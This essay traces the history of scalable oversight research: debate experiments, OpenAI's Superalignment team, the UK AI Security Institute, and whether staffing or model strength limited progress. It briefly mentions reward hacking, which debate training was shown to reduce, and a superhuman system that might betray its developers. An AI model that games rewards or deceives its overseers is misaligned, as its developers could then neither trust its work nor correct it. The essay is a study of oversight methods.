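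### Would a better benchmark have helped?

A shared benchmark would probably have prevented several years of confusion. Researchers could have found out sooner how much of debate's advantage came from hiding the text from the judge, and how much remained when the consultant didn't have to lie. It might also have made it easier for Ought to tell a bad method from a bad test.

But a lack of tests doesn't explain why it took until 2026 to show that debate training can reduce reward hacking. That experiment needed problems with known answers, which researchers already had. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used school mathematics problems from 2021, which were hard enough for the models of that time, though they are too easy for current ones.

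A benchmark with known answers also wouldn't have given developers much reason to adopt debate. To justify the extra resources, debate would have to improve work like the water-mains report, which has no verifiable reward.

The most useful new tests may be ones where the answer arrives later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training cutoff, along with tasks that only experts can judge. The councillor's tax forecast would work similarly, since she can't tell today whether it is right but will know the actual income in a year. With hundreds of old forecasts that the models haven't seen, researchers could check whether debates would have led judges to the better ones.

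No test of this kind can safely settle whether a superhuman system would betray its developers if it had the chance. The obstacle is the lack of a known correct answer, which a better benchmark can't supply. But for much of the work that models do today, such as town budgets and reports on water mains, people could find most of the answers if someone paid for their time.

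## Would more researchers, or stronger models, have made it faster?

Tests like these need researchers to design and run them, and few people have worked on scalable oversight. For most of the field's history, the available models were also too weak to fill the roles that the 2018 proposals gave them. Earlier hiring would have sped up progress if the main shortage was researchers, but if it was capable models, even a larger field would mostly have had to wait for them.

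### How many people worked on it

Nobody has counted scalable oversight researchers year by year, so an estimate has to combine figures that measure different things. The three proposals of 2018 had ten authors in total, and not all of them worked on the subject full-time. Early in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people, at a company of roughly 400. That July, OpenAI launched a larger team called Superalignment, which probably grew to around 30.

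Outside OpenAI, most of the work on debate came from a group around Sam Bowman, who held positions at New York University and Anthropic. In his 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he thanked about 50 people for contributions or advice, but far fewer spent most of their time on debate. The list includes Irving, Christiano and Leike, who worked elsewhere, and people who had helped write the QuALITY reading questions.

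Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the closest thing to a census. It estimates full-time staff for dozens of research areas, based on about two hours' work per area. It puts 2 to 20 people on weak-to-strong generalization, 1 to 10 on using AI systems to supervise the improvement of others, and 5 to 10 on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work given enough training and data. It names a few people who work on debate but gives no total.

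| Date | People | Who the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | Authors of the three proposals |
| Early 2023 | About 7 | OpenAI's scalable alignment team |
| Late 2023 | About 30 | OpenAI's Superalignment team, including work on other safety methods |
| 2023 | About 50 | Contributors and advisers to the NYU and Anthropic work |
| 2025 | 8 to 40 | The three areas estimated by Arb Research, which overlap and leave out most work on debate |

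Based on these figures, probably 10 to 20 people worked on scalable oversight around 2019, counting Ought, and several dozen have since 2023. Either estimate could be off by a factor of two, because researchers divide their time and companies don't publish staff lists.

Technical AI safety had roughly 300 full-time researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Even 40 people working on scalable oversight would be only about 7% of the 2025 total. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) found that the field grew slowly until 2020 and rapidly after that, but it puts scalable oversight in a miscellaneous category, so it doesn't show whether scalable oversight grew as fast as the rest of the field.

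Aschenbrenner argued that the lack of progress by 2023 was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable, because so little effort had gone into it. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. His point is fair for methods nobody had tried properly, but it applies less well to obfuscated arguments, an obstacle that a handful of people at OpenAI found within about two years of starting.

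### Teams that kept breaking up

The shortage of researchers mattered more because the teams rarely stayed together. Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated argument problem in December 2020, just as the OpenAI group was dispersing. Irving had already moved to DeepMind. Christiano left and began working on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Barnes later founded METR, which tests what AI models can do. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI.

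The next debate trials with people, from NYU in 2022, did not test the long, branching arguments that had defeated the honest side at OpenAI, because their writers produced only one argument each, or one argument and one reply. The OpenAI experiments needed no AI model. Someone could have continued them in 2021 with a few good debaters and patient judges, but Irving was still asking for more of them in 2026.

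Much of the evidence from the next few years came from one circle of researchers. Bowman co-wrote the papers on both 2022 debate trials, the first sandwiching experiment and the 2023 debates between skilled human debaters, which he described as an intensive effort over many months. The debate studies used QuALITY, a dataset his NYU colleagues had created, so for about two years most of the evidence on debate concerned short stories. A second group of similar size, working on different questions, might have shown much sooner how far the results depended on hiding the text from the judge.

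#### Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised by far the most resources. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were to lead it for four years, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team published its weak-to-strong experiments that December. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

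The paper on CriticGPT came out a month later. It did not test training on the critic's labels, which McAleese and colleagues had thought too expensive. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power would presumably have been enough to run that test. As of 2025, Arb Research listed no named successor to the team.

Some of the knowledge survived. Leike went to Anthropic to lead a similar team, and Samuel Arnesen, who had trained debaters at NYU, worked on OpenAI's code reviewer a year later. But a new team usually starts with a new agenda, which may not include the old team's next experiment.

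At DeepMind, by contrast, Kenton led the large debate trial in 2024 and then, in 2026, the training experiment that the trial had left undone. This is only one example, but the experiment is also debate's strongest result so far.

#### From the UK government to Resolution

After DeepMind, Irving became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safe. Its alignment team tried to make it easier for newcomers to help. Pfau's April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, described how the team was breaking a safety case for debate into smaller problems. Each would be a precise theoretical statement or a clean experiment, so that many researchers could work in parallel. The team also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million program to fund outside research.

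This suggests one reason why hiring more researchers earlier might not have helped much on its own. Ten new researchers in 2021 would have found three broad proposals and one unsolved problem, but no list of manageable questions. Writing that list took people who already knew the subject well.

The AISI team had perhaps 5 to 10 people, but it did a large share of the work on debate in 2025. Arb Research lists six debate publications for that year, and at least three came wholly or partly from AISI, including prover-estimator debate and the safety case sketch.

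This team also partly broke up in 2026. Irving left for family reasons and founded Resolution with two AISI colleagues and the leaders of Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Scalable oversight is only one of its subjects, alongside learning theory, game theory and models' personalities.

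Resolution argues for a single large organization partly because it would provide continuity. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will get very few chances to build on each other's work (six over three years).

Money may no longer be the main constraint. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the things limiting how much of the available funding gets spent, and admits it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It doesn't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI also found strong junior people much easier to hire than senior ones. The early breakups probably contributed to the shortage of senior people. Hardly anyone worked on debate in 2018, so few people can have eight years' experience of it in 2026.

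### What had to wait for better models

Irving knew from the start that models would be a problem. He and Askell wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (February 2019) that debates in natural language were well beyond the AI systems of the time. Instead of waiting for better models, they proposed social science experiments with people as both debaters, which could later guide debates between machines. They wanted psychologists and other social scientists to help design the experiments, since most AI safety researchers had no training in studying people.

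People are imperfect stand-ins for models in debate experiments. A human liar may hesitate and give himself away, which a model wouldn't do. Experts may have practiced only telling the truth about their subject. An experiment with weak liars could therefore make honesty look like the winning strategy when a more practiced liar would have beaten an honest opponent.

Even small details could spoil a test. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, Irving and Askell had a layperson watch two debaters, then showed the transcript to other laypeople. The first layperson believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater didn't notice and so didn't correct. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

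One of their requirements for a good test was that the complete argument for the right answer be too long to fit into the debate. Otherwise, one side can write it out and the exchange adds little. Many later trials failed to meet this requirement. In the trials with short stories, a single quote could often settle the question.

Irving and Askell also suspected that debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and would make weaker judges worse. If so, early AI judges might have been too weak for debate to help, however many researchers ran the trials. The result for Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy fell almost to chance after debates, fits this.

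#### A method that failed first and worked later

RLHF itself needed a better model before it worked on language. According to Irving, Christiano and Alec Radford tried it on language at OpenAI in the summer of 2017, and it didn't work. In 2022, a paper Christiano co-authored used it successfully on GPT-3. The later project also had more staff, more data and years of refinement, so the model wasn't the only difference. But when a model can barely write a sentence, people have little basis for preferring one output to another, and more labelers wouldn't have changed that.

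The same test can be applied to the experiments on oversight:

| Experiment | Published | Could a larger field have done it much earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Long debates between people | 2020 and 2023 | Yes, because it needed no AI |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2023 | Probably, on a smaller scale, once GPT-3 existed in several sizes in 2020 |
| AI debates about whole stories | 2023 and 2024 | Probably not, since GPT-3 could read only a few pages at once |
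| AI debates about graduate-level science | 2024 | No, because earlier models knew too little |
| Debate training on competition mathematics | 2026 | Perhaps by a year |
| AI debates with dozens of replies | Not yet | No |

Reading a story isn't enough, because a debater also has to answer its opponent, which Anthropic's models before Claude 2 had failed to do.

Demonstrating debate on science questions had to wait longer. Bowman wanted to test it on GPQA, a set of questions by experts in biology, chemistry and physics. Other specialists in the same field can answer them, but scientists from other fields struggle even with Google and plenty of time. That makes them a good substitute for questions the judge can't answer. In 2023, GPT-4 with a search engine got only 39% right, compared with 25% for guessing. A debater that doesn't know the answer can't help a judge find it, and Bowman concluded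 that full demonstrations "will need to wait for better LLMs."

Long AI debates are not yet feasible because models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. Irving takes this as evidence that current experiments don't resemble the superhuman case. More researchers could run thousands of short AI debates now, but to study long ones they would still have to use people in place of models, as Irving and Askell proposed in 2019.

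### What the dates show

Results should follow hiring and stop when teams dissolve if the limit was people, but cluster soon after better models appear if the limit was models. The timing of results in 2023 can't distinguish between these explanations, because GPT-4 came out that March and Superalignment started that July.

Some of the timing suggests that stronger models would have made it faster. Khan and colleagues published their debates in February 2024, three months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, their AI judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B within five months of its release. Neither team was large. But researchers tend to use the newest model whether they need it or not, so a short delay is weak evidence unless an older model would have failed. An older model probably would have failed in debates about whole stories.

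The gap after 2020 favors people. Models improved, but the physics debates didn't depend on them, and they stopped anyway.

The most informative year may be 2025, when models became much better at reasoning. If weak models had been holding debate training back, it should have taken off then. Instead, much of the year's work on debate was theoretical, and a good part of it came from one small team. DeepMind didn't publish its training result until August 2026, although models of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class had been available since 2025. Some of that delay is the normal time research takes. A few more teams with access to such models could probably have shortened the delay, and might also have tried harder questions than mathematics problems.

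The shortage of researchers and the weakness of models both eased in 2026. New groups entered the field, including the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, which noted how little public work there was on using debate as a training reward. The team could test capable debaters by paying for access to commercial models instead of training its own. Stronger models let a small group run experiments that only a few companies could have attempted three years earlier.

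Models can also do some of the researchers' work. Anthropic's automated research on weak-to-strong generalization was close to an experiment in adding researchers without changing the models they study. The extra labor greatly improved results on the original test but brought no clear gain on a production model. More human researchers might have run into the same problem.

Resolution is betting heavily on this kind of labor. It argues that coding agents have been good enough to run experiments automatically since late 2025, but still lack the judgment to choose which ones are worth running. If that is right, experienced people will still be scarce even when there are enough capable models.

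At a rough estimate, a field several times larger could have run the human debates and a small weak-to-strong experiment two or three years earlier, and started debate training about one year earlier. It could have done little to advance AI debates before 2023.

### Companies that had the staff

The leading AI companies, though, already had people who could have done this work. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models' behavior, mostly in post-training. Many of them run reinforcement learning on large models every day, and debate training requires the same skill. Moving ten of them could have doubled the number of people training debaters. Arb's review also puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies covered.

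Aschenbrenner gives a more sympathetic account of OpenAI, which he said would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but could find few good ones. Both accounts could be true, because few outsiders specialized in alignment and the company had plenty of able engineers whom it preferred to use elsewhere.

Safety researchers made similar choices. By 2025, Bowman was leading Anthropic's work on testing models for bad behavior. Ethan Perez, a co-author of several debate trials, was leading its work on control, meaning methods for preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful goals. Shlegeris had also become a leading figure in control. These are reasonable subjects for people who expect dangerous models soon, because control doesn't require first working out how to train an honest one. Still, each move took experience away from scalable oversight, which was a very small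 field.

Irving and his co-founders at Resolution say that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory. He thinks they trust experiments because experiments have worked for decades, even where results on today's models may not carry over to superhuman ones. The founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they expected urgent work on current models to pull them away from other approaches.

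Resolution is raising money based on this criticism, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. The companies are also still working on scalable oversight. DeepMind has a team for amplified oversight, and Leike leads one at Anthropic called Scalable Alignment.

By Leike's own account, his team made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks in 2025. A shortage of researchers or weak models can't easily explain this, because the team had experienced researchers and some of the best models in the world.
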